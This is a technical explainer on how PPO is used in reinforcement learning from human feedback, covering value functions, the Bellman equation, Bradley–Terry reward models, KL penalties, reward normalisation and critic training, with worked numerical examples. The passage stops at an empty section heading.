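# PPO in reinforcement learning from human feedback: the critic, advantage estimation and the Bellman equation

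## Text generation as a decision process, and where the critic fits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any complete response a single score. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. The classic version uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. PPO adds another network, the critic. A response may contain hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) but receives only one score at the end, which doesn't show which tokens helped. The critic predicts this final score from each unfinished response, and PPO uses the predictions to decide which tokens to make more likely.

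The method was first developed outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long, with feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. They used two older algorithms, A2C and TRPO, the latter a predecessor of PPO. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to text, using PPO and a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Human judges preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.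 In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to the open-ended requests of OpenAI's customers, producing InstructGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it was common knowledge when ChatGPT came out that OpenAI had used a variant of PPO, and many early efforts elsewhere started with PPO.

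### A response as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a problem as a Markov decision process, in which at each step an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For text, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is always the old state with the chosen token appended. Once the prompt is given, the only randomness comes from sampling tokens, whereas in a game or in robotics the environment may also respond unpredictably. The episode ends when the model emits its end-of-text token or reaches a length limit, which for InstructGPT was about a thousand tokens.

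The language model is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In their style tasks it wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so each prompt had about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. No table can hold a prediction for each of these, so the critic has to be a network that generalises from the few it has seen in training.

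Ouyang and colleagues instead call their setting a "bandit environment", in which each episode has a single decision. The model receives a prompt, responds and gets a reward, and the episode ends, so the entire response is one action. Yet they also penalise the model at every token for diverging from its starting point, which treats tokens as steps. The two descriptions assign the same total reward to a response, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) switches between them. A critic has only the average score for the prompt to predict when the whole response is one decision. Treating each token as a decision lets it make a new prediction after every token, and the changes between predictions can show where a response went right or wrong.

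A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step it lies in the future. In RLHF it is usually 1, as it was for Stiennon and colleagues. Lambert's reason is that the goal is to optimise the complete response, not the individual token. A discount would also make the final score count for very little at the start of a long response. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a score that arrives after 500 tokens would count at the first token for less than 1% of its size.

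### Return, value and the Bellman equation

Let $r_t$ be the reward that follows token $a_t$. The return from step $t$ is the sum of rewards from there to the end of the response:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Three further quantities rest on it. The value of a state is the expected return if the current policy finishes the response from there. The action value is the same expectation with the next token already chosen, and the advantage is the difference between them:

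$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a], \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Its average over the policy's choices is always zero.

The Bellman equation links the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Write $s'$ for the text $s$ with token $a$ added, and let the value be zero once the response has ended. Then for a fixed policy

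$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

Another Bellman equation, for the optimal policy, takes the maximum over actions instead of the average. PPO's critic uses the fixed-policy form because it predicts the current policy's expected return.

The equation follows from the definition of return, as a response of two tokens is enough to show:

$$
\begin{aligned}
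V^\pi(s_0) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 \mid s_0\,] \\
&= \sum_{a_0} \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_1 \mid s_1]\,\big] \\
&= \sum_{a_0} \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma V^\pi(s_1)\,\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the definition of value. The second groups the possible responses by their first token. In the third, only one reward remains after $s_1$, so its expectation is by definition the value of $s_1$. The same step applies at each token of a longer response.

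In this example, which uses invented numbers, a policy answers a yes-or-no question with one word and one punctuation mark. There is no discount, and the only reward is a score at the end.

| Response | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes. | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600 | 1.0 |
| Yes! | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.150 | 0.5 |
| No. | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.2 |
| No! | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | −0.2 |

The prompt's value is 0.675, the average of the four scores weighted by their probabilities. The Bellman equation gives the same value in two steps. The value after "Yes" is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the value after "No" is 0. The prompt's value is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.675.

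Because transitions are deterministic, the action value of a token is $r(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s')$, with no average over possible next states. If a token earns no reward itself and $\gamma = 1$, its advantage is the change in value it causes. "Yes" raises the expected score from 0.675 to 0.9, giving an advantage of 0.225, while "No" lowers it to zero, giving an advantage of −0.675. Calculating every token's advantage exactly in this way requires the true values, but PPO has only a critic, whose predictions approximate those values and satisfy the Bellman equation only roughly.

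### Why a critic is allowed

PPO belongs to the family of policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by following the slope of its expected return. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's weights and $J(\theta)$ for the expected return over the training prompts. With $\gamma = 1$,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction to move the weights to make the token $a_t$ more likely, and the return $G_t$ sets how far to move. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum over tokens. Computing the expectation exactly is infeasible, so the algorithm estimates it by averaging over sampled responses.

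Such an average can be very noisy. Suppose every score in the table were 10 points higher, which doesn't change which response is better. For the weight that raises the odds of "Yes" against "No", the gradient of the log-probability is 0.25 for "Yes" and −0.75 for "No". Averaged over the punctuation, a sampled "Yes" contributes 10.9 × 0.25, about 2.7, and a sampled "No" contributes 10 × (−0.75) = −7.5. The true slope is the average of the two contributions, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.17. An estimate from a few samples would mostly reflect how many of each happened to be drawn.

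The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s_t)$ from the return before multiplying. At any state, the expected contribution of the baseline is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big] &= b(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)} \\
&= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
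&= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The probabilities of all tokens sum to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero. Subtracting the baseline therefore does not change the expected gradient. In the example, a baseline of 10.675 (the value of the prompt after the shift) changes the two contributions to 0.06 and 0.51, and their expected value is still 0.17.

This is why a critic can be used as the baseline. The gradient stays correct on average as long as $b$ does not depend on the token just sampled, so even an untested network can supply it. A poor critic in this role only adds noise, as *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) also points out. The paper shows that the baseline may even use information hidden from the policy, provided that this information is independent of the current token given the text so far. This condition allows a reference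 answer fixed in advance but rules out the later tokens of the same response and the reward it received.

A good baseline is close to the value of the state, because subtracting it from the return then leaves, on average, the advantage. Lambert, following a list by Schulman and colleagues, says that weighting by the advantage gives the lowest variance in theory, if the advantage can be computed accurately. This requires the state's value, which the critic estimates. That value depends on the policy, so the critic has to keep learning as the policy changes.

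The guarantee covers only the case where the algorithm subtracts the critic's prediction from the observed return. PPO commonly also uses the critic's later predictions in place of some of the rewards (bootstrapping), and then an error in the critic can bias the gradient as well as make it noisier.

### Four networks and one iteration

A PPO run on a language model involves four networks.

| Network | What it computes | Do its weights change during PPO? |
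|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each possible next token | Yes |
| Reference model | The same, from a frozen copy of the starting policy | No |
| Reward model | One score for a complete response | No |
| Critic | The expected return from each partial response | Yes |

The count is of roles, which can share a network. Some implementations build the critic as a small extra output on the policy network, as in the pseudocode of *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, whereas Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own weights. The networks can also differ in size. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, using a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each for all three.

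An iteration with these settings starts by collecting data, and no weights change during this stage. The policy receives a batch of 512 prompts and samples a response to each. The reward model scores each finished response. The reference model computes its own probability for each token, and the difference between its log-probability and the policy's is used as a small penalty on that token. This KL penalty keeps the policy from producing text that the reward model can't score reliably. The critic makes a prediction at every position in every response. The algorithm then uses the rewards and predictions to calculate an advantage for each token, with a weighted sum called generalized advantage estimation (GAE).

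The algorithm then updates the policy and the critic. It splits the 512 responses at random into eight minibatches of 64 and takes a step on each. For the policy, the step raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. PPO's clipped objective removes the incentive to move any token's probability much more than 20% from its value under the policy that generated the response. For the critic, the step reduces the squared error between its predictions and the returns. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the option of combining the two losses in a weighted sum. The batch is then discarded, and the new policy generates responses to the next 512 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues went through each batch once, and Stiennon and colleagues went through it four times. The InstructGPT runs used 256,000 responses in total, over about 500 iterations,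 on about 31,000 distinct prompts.

### The critic's departure and return

Much recent training of language models omits the critic. The best-known alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. Lambert says GRPO is appealing because it saves the memory that another large network would occupy and avoids training a critic from a language model, for which research has not settled on best practices. However, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token is good or bad.

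Critics have since come back into use. VAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two 2025 works cited in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), used critics to train reasoning models. Venkatraman and colleagues argue for the critic because it can credit individual tokens and removes the need to generate a group of responses and wait for the slowest. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, report that a carefully designed critic matched or beat a group baseline on mathematical problems with only one response sampled per prompt. Most of this newer evidence comes from puzzles, code and mathematics, where a written rule can check the answer, so it applies only indirectly to reward models trained on human comparisons.

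## Turning human comparisons into a reward for every token

PPO needs a reward for every token, but people compare only complete responses. Ziegler and colleagues asked for comparisons because people in their early experiments struggled to give consistent numerical ratings. People also disagree about which response is best. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reward model therefore has to treat each choice as probabilistic.

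### The Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that people are more likely to choose a response with a higher score. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response in a pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. The probability of that choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

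Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_w)}$ gives the second form, and $\sigma$ is the name for this function, the sigmoid.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum. Reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise, the pairwise loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

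Two equal scores imply a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it trails by 1, the loss is 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the lead $\Delta$ is $-(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, so pairs in the wrong order affect training most, and pairs already in the right order by a wide margin hardly affect it. Ziegler and colleagues used the same exponentials with four responses in the denominator instead of two. They printed their formula without its minus sign, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) omits the sign from its pairwise loss too. Minimising either formula as printed would teach the model to give rejected responses higher scores.

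Reward models fit real choices only loosely. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models. They trained their reward models for one pass over 92,858 comparisons. On new pairs, the 1-billion-parameter model gave the human-preferred summary the higher score 63% of the time, the 2.8-billion model 67% and the 6.9-billion model 69%. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two scores, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, but did not closely match the probabilities it predicts.

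### What the comparisons leave open

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and the loss is exactly the same. Two responses that score 1.2 and 0.2 imply a 73% preference for the first, and so do two that score 7.2 and 6.2. Human comparisons therefore can't show whether a score of 7 on one prompt marks a better response than a score of 1 on another.

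Comparisons only loosely constrain the average level of a reward model's scores, as results from Huang and colleagues illustrate. They trained each size of reward model with four random seeds. The four 2.8-billion-parameter models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, but their average scores had a standard deviation of 2.4, more than the typical spread of scores within a single model (1.4).

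Like a baseline, the constant leaves the policy's expected gradient unchanged, but it shifts every value the critic has to predict. The scale of the scores is less arbitrary, because under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 1 always means a probability of about 73% that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

### From raw score to usable score

The reward model is a language model with a new output layer, which produces one number at each position instead of a probability for every possible next token. The algorithm keeps only the number at the last token, where the network has the whole response as input. Huang and colleagues apply the loss only at the end-of-text token, so the model isn't trained to produce meaningful numbers at earlier positions. In one of their examples, the earlier numbers ranged from about −7 to 0.2, and the final score was 0.65. Misplacing the score is a common error.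 In *Lecture 4*, Lambert warns of code that puts it in the last slot of the padded batch instead of at the last token generated. Training then continues on the wrong rewards without an error message.

Next comes normalisation. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) traces the procedure in OpenAI's code. The code samples responses from the reference model, measures the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat s$ of their scores, and replaces each score $r$ with

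$$g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\hat s}, \qquad b = -\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat s}$$

With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, for instance, a raw score of 5 becomes 1. Normalisation was meant to keep the reward scale consistent. In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times, each time with a fresh output layer. Without normalisation, the same KL penalty would have had a larger or smaller effect relative to the reward after each retraining.

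Stiennon and colleagues only shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same. There is little evidence that centring improves training. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that it made runs slightly easier to compare and that any effect on optimisation was probably beneficial. Comparing reward models is a stronger reason to normalise. For this purpose, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measured each model's mean and standard deviation over 5,000 outputs, ten for each of 500 prompts. Neither procedure removes the per-prompt constant, because each subtracts the same mean from the scores for every prompt. After dividing by the standard deviation, a gap of 1 also no longer corresponds to a 73% preference.

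A response that doesn't end properly can also receive a fixed negative reward. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, a continuation had to contain a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens. The code cut the text at that full stop and gave any continuation without one a reward of −1. Huang and colleagues apply the same rule to the end-of-text token. A summary that reaches the length limit without this token gets −1 instead of its score, because the reward model was trained to give meaningful scores only at that token. The rule also discourages long summaries.

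Giving every unfinished response a score of −1 penalizes it only if finished responses usually score higher. In one sample from Huang and colleagues, a reward model gave a finished summary by the starting model −3.4, so an unfinished one would have scored higher. *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for Hugging Face's training library TRL, instead recommends subtracting a fixed amount from an unfinished response's score, and its example command sets that amount to 1. An unfinished response that would have scored 3 then gets 2 instead of −1.

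The last adjustment to the score is clipping, which limits the influence of extreme scores. Zheng and colleagues normalise the scores and then clip them to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, a tight bound of $\delta = 0.3$ kept training stable for a time, but the same trends continued and suggested that the model would later collapse into repetitive patterns. If normalised scores followed a bell curve, about three quarters would lie outside this bound, so most responses would receive one of two rewards. Looser bounds led to higher rewards, but higher rewards did not mean better responses in human evaluation. Zheng and colleagues recommend a loose bound together with other constraints on the policy. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation, without centring or clipping, made little difference to their training curves.

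### The reward at each token

The algorithm now combines the score with the KL penalty. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$r_t = -\beta\,\big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big] + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term in brackets is the log-ratio, which is positive when the policy gives the token a higher probability than the reference model does. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for this difference. The log-probabilities come from the policy that generated the response, and they stay fixed while PPO trains on that batch.

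The rewards of a complete response add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The last logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This average is never negative, although the logarithm for a single response can be. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the text within the range where the reward model is reliable, and also to keep the policy's choices varied. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, because the human judges did not assess those qualities.

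Suppose a response has four tokens, $\beta = 0.1$ and a score of 1.0.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL term | Score | Reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 | | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.0 | −0.10 | | −0.10 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.3 | −0.03 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The log-ratios add up to 1.6, so the policy is about five times as likely as the reference model to produce this response. The penalty is 0.16, which leaves a return of 0.84. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Hugging Face's article works through a similar case but omits the minus sign, which would reward the policy for drifting from the reference model.

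Almost all of the reward signal arrives at the last token. People compared whole responses, so the reward model produces one score per response, and the rewards at earlier tokens measure only how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. Without discounting, the score contributes equally to every token's return, so it doesn't show which tokens were mistakes.

Some implementations then whiten these rewards, which means subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, to stop the size of the gradients from varying with the scale of the rewards. OpenAI's 2019 code whitened the rewards before computing advantages, but added the original mean back after rescaling. If the example were a whole batch, its mean would be 0.21 and its standard deviation 0.44. The whitened rewards would be −0.59, −0.43, −0.70 and 1.72, or −0.38, −0.22, −0.49 and 1.93 with the mean added back.

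In both versions, whitening shifts every token's reward by the same amount as well as rescaling it, which turns the second token's small bonus into a penalty. The shift adds up over the response, so longer responses are penalised more. Adding the mean back reduces the shift in this example but doesn't remove it. Standardising one score per response, as in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), avoids this problem because the shift then doesn't depend on length.

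This may explain a result from Huang and colleagues. Their models wrote shorter summaries when trained with reward whitening, and a GPT-3.5 judge preferred those summaries less often. Among summaries of similar length, models trained with and without whitening did about equally well. TRL leaves reward whitening off by default.

### Placing and sizing the KL term

The KL term can go into the policy's loss instead of the reward. Lambert describes putting it in the loss as GRPO's approach and putting it in the reward as PPO's. When the penalty is part of the reward, it is also part of the return, so each token's return includes the penalties for later drift as well as its own. In the example, the first token's return includes the full penalty of 0.16. A KL term in the loss acts on each position separately, so the penalty at the first token depends only on that token's log-ratio of 0.5. The critic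 then doesn't have to predict the penalty, and Lambert notes that this keeps the penalty from interacting with advantage estimation.

Moving the same log-ratio from the reward to the loss would not work, however. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the log-ratio is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, and its average over the policy's choices is zero. On average, such a term would not hold the policy back at all. One alternative, known as k2, is half the squared log-ratio:

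$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big)^2 = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the tokens come from the current policy, the average of this expression is the gradient of the KL divergence at that position.

TRL's PPO trainer puts the penalty in the reward, with $\beta = 0.05$ by default. verl's documentation page, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, describes putting it in either the reward or the loss. The loss version is off by default, has a coefficient of 0.001, and replaces the penalty in the reward when turned on. An OpenRLHF example trains a model on mathematics problems with k2 in the loss and a coefficient of 0.00001. These coefficients are not directly comparable, because the two placements act on the policy differently and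 the effect of each coefficient depends on the scale of the rewards.

Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range of $\beta$, the coefficient of the penalty in the reward. Zheng and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.05 critical for stable training over many steps. They report that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect.

A fixed $\beta$ sets the price of drift but not the amount. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 throughout, yet two of their 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, and the judge preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that runs with the same $\beta$ could drift by very different amounts, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

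$$e = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL} - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

Suppose the target is 6 and the policy has reached 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. At this maximum rate, $\beta$ takes 35 batches to double. The adaptive version makes drift comparable across runs, but it changes the reward during training, and the critic has to adjust. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* used a fixed $\beta$ (0.02 in most runs), but the researchers chose it by hand to keep divergence within a reasonable range.

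### Spreading the final score over the response

Several methods are meant to give the earlier tokens a more informative reward. Some use human feedback on intermediate steps, which is expensive to collect, and others take per-token rewards from a policy trained directly on preferences. Another option, which needs fewer resources, is to divide the existing score among the tokens. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this.

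Chan and colleagues proposed one of them in 2024. It gives a larger share of the score to tokens with higher attention weights in the reward model, which set how strongly the network draws on each token. In the four-token example, invented shares of 10%, 20%, 60% and 10% would change the rewards to 0.05, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.07, with the total still 0.84. Koo and colleagues object that a token's attention weight may not reflect its effect on the score.

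Koo and colleagues estimate this effect more directly with SHAP and LIME, two standard tools for explaining a model's output. Both mask different sets of tokens, record how the score changes, and fit a simple linear model with one coefficient per token. The researchers convert the coefficients into positive shares that sum to 1, then mix the resulting rewards with the original one. The mixing weights are the learned "reward shape". Bayesian optimisation, a search procedure, proposes weights, PPO trains briefly with them on 80 samples, and the average reward on held-out prompts guides the next proposal. After 25 trials, the best weights are used in a full PPO run.

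Dividing the score among tokens without changing the total leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, so the best policy stays the same. Koo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different proof. This does not guarantee that PPO will move towards that policy, because PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onwards, while the shares depend on the complete response. In the example above, the fourth token receives credit for a tenth of the score, even if it alone determined whether the score was 1 or −1. The return then understates that token's effect, and PPO's gradient may no longer match the gradient of the original objective.

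Koo and colleagues trained models on two dialogue datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's, with a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the last token | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Attention shares | 51.4% | 61.4% |
| SHAP shares | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| LIME shares | 54.4% | 59.2% |
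| Learned mix with SHAP and LIME | 56.3% | 64.8% |
| Learned mix with SHAP, LIME and attention | 51.0% | 59.6% |

All nine variants they tested beat the ordinary reward on HH-RLHF, but four fell below it on UltraFeedback. Adding attention to the mix of SHAP and LIME lowered the win rate by about five points on both datasets. The gains from spreading the score therefore depend heavily on the method and the data. Picking the best of the nine variants after seeing the results also overstates the gain a new user should expect.

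## Building and training the critic

At each point in a response, the critic predicts the remaining return, which is the final score minus the KL penalties on the remaining tokens. Like the reward model, it is a language model with a new output layer that produces one number at each position. It takes the prompt and response together as input. In a style task described in Huang and colleagues' Hugging Face article on OpenAI's 2019 code, the prompt has 64 tokens and the response has 24, so the critic produces 88 numbers. PPO uses only those that relate to the response.

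A language model processes text from left to right, so the critic's prediction at each token depends only on the text up to and including that token. One pass over a finished response therefore yields a prediction for every partial response. The value of $s_t$, the text before token $a_t$, is the prediction at the token just before $a_t$. If the code uses the prediction at $a_t$ instead, the baseline depends on the sampled token, and the gradient estimate is no longer correct on average.

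### One network or two

The 2019 code makes the critic a second output layer on the policy network. This saves memory and computation, because one pass gives both the next-token probabilities and the value. But training the critic also changes the weights that generate the text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic a separate network so that its updates would not partially destroy the pretrained policy early in training. Their critic was the same size as the policy and the reward model (1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters) and started with the reward model's weights.

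Ziegler and colleagues tried to merge the policy with the reward model, but the shared network overfitted the reward labels. They had at most 60,000 labelled samples for the reward model and two million episodes for the policy, so keeping the network good at both tasks took too many passes over the labels. A critic doesn't have this imbalance because it learns from the same episodes as the policy.

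Separate networks can also differ in size, as they did in the largest runs of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL* also uses a separate critic, which the example configuration loads from the same model as the policy. To save GPU memory, NeMo RL, the company's training library, can move the networks on and off the GPU in turn.

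### Starting from the reward model

A reward model is a natural starting point for the critic because it already maps a prompt and a response to a number on the right scale, and its weights contain information about what people prefer. However, it was trained to score finished responses, while the critic has to predict the score an unfinished response is expected to get once it is complete.

Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a spider has, and the response so far is "A spider has". The policy finishes with "eight legs" 70% of the time, which scores 2, and with "six legs" 30% of the time, which scores −1. Leaving out the KL penalty, the value of the prefix is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1. The reward model isn't trained to output 1.1 for this prefix. "A spider has" deserves a low score as a complete answer, and a reward model trained only at the last token may output almost any number for it.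 The value also depends on the policy. If training raises the chance of "eight legs" to 90%, the value rises to 1.7, but the reward model's output for the prefix doesn't change.

The critic can instead start from an ordinary language model with a new output layer. OpenAI's 2019 code sets all the weights of the critic's output layer to zero, whereas the reward model's output layer starts with small random weights. The critic therefore starts by predicting 0 for every text, which is a reasonable first guess in that setting because the normalised scores average 0 for the starting policy. If the critic shares a network with the policy, the zero weights also keep the critic's first update from changing the shared layers, because the gradient that reaches them is the prediction error multiplied by the output layer's weights.

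### The value loss and its clipped version

Let $\phi$ stand for the critic's weights and $\hat R_t$ for the target at step $t$. The critic minimises the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat R_t)^2\big]$$

Zheng and colleagues write the target as the observed return, while other implementations mix in the critic's own earlier predictions. Squared error suits the purpose because the prediction that minimises it is the mean. For the spider prefix, the expected loss of a prediction $v$ is

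$$0.7\,(v - 2)^2 + 0.3\,(v + 1)^2$$

and its slope is zero at $v = 1.1$, the value. Absolute error would instead favour the median, which is 2. At $v = 1.1$ the loss is still 1.89, the variance of the score. Even a perfect critic therefore has a positive loss wherever a prefix can end well or badly, and the size of the loss alone doesn't show whether a critic is good.

Only the critic's parameters $\phi$ change while it trains on a batch. The responses, rewards and targets stay fixed, and NVIDIA's library reuses the same targets on every pass over the batch. Keeping the targets fixed matters most when they contain the critic's own predictions, because if the gradient also flowed through the targets, training could reduce the loss by moving the targets towards the predictions.

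Many implementations also limit how far a prediction can move in one batch. OpenAI's 2019 code did this, following the original PPO code. Let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the critic's prediction before the update, which also stays fixed. The clipped loss for one position is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big((V_\phi - \hat R)^2,\; (V_{\text{clip}} - \hat R)^2\Big), \qquad V_{\text{clip}} = \text{clip}\big(V_\phi,\; V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon,\; V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon\big)$$

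Take an old prediction of 0.5, a target of 1.5 and $\epsilon = 0.2$.

| New prediction | After clipping | Larger squared error | Effect on the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.81 (both equal) | Moves towards 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.64 (clipped) | None |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.69 (unclipped) | Moves towards 1.5 |

Once the prediction has moved more than 0.2 towards the target, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped error. The clipped error no longer depends on $\phi$, so its gradient is zero. A prediction that has moved away from the target still gets the full correction.

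PPO's clip on the critic is in units of reward, whereas its clip on the policy limits a ratio of probabilities, which has no units. An $\epsilon$ of 0.2 is therefore loose for the critic if returns vary by a tenth of a point and very tight if they vary by ten. At that setting, a critic that starts at 0 and should predict 5 would need about 25 batches to get there. NVIDIA's library leaves value clipping off by default. Its example recipe sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2, but also rescales the scores to between −1 and 1.

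Value clipping has little experimental support. Zheng and colleagues found that it conflicted with adjustments to the advantages. Two configurations converged in their tests. One combined reward scaling with value clipping, and the other normalised and clipped only the rewards and advantages. They advised against mixing such adjustments. Yet their recommended recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the rewards and also clips the value loss, which matches neither configuration.

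### Giving the critic a head start

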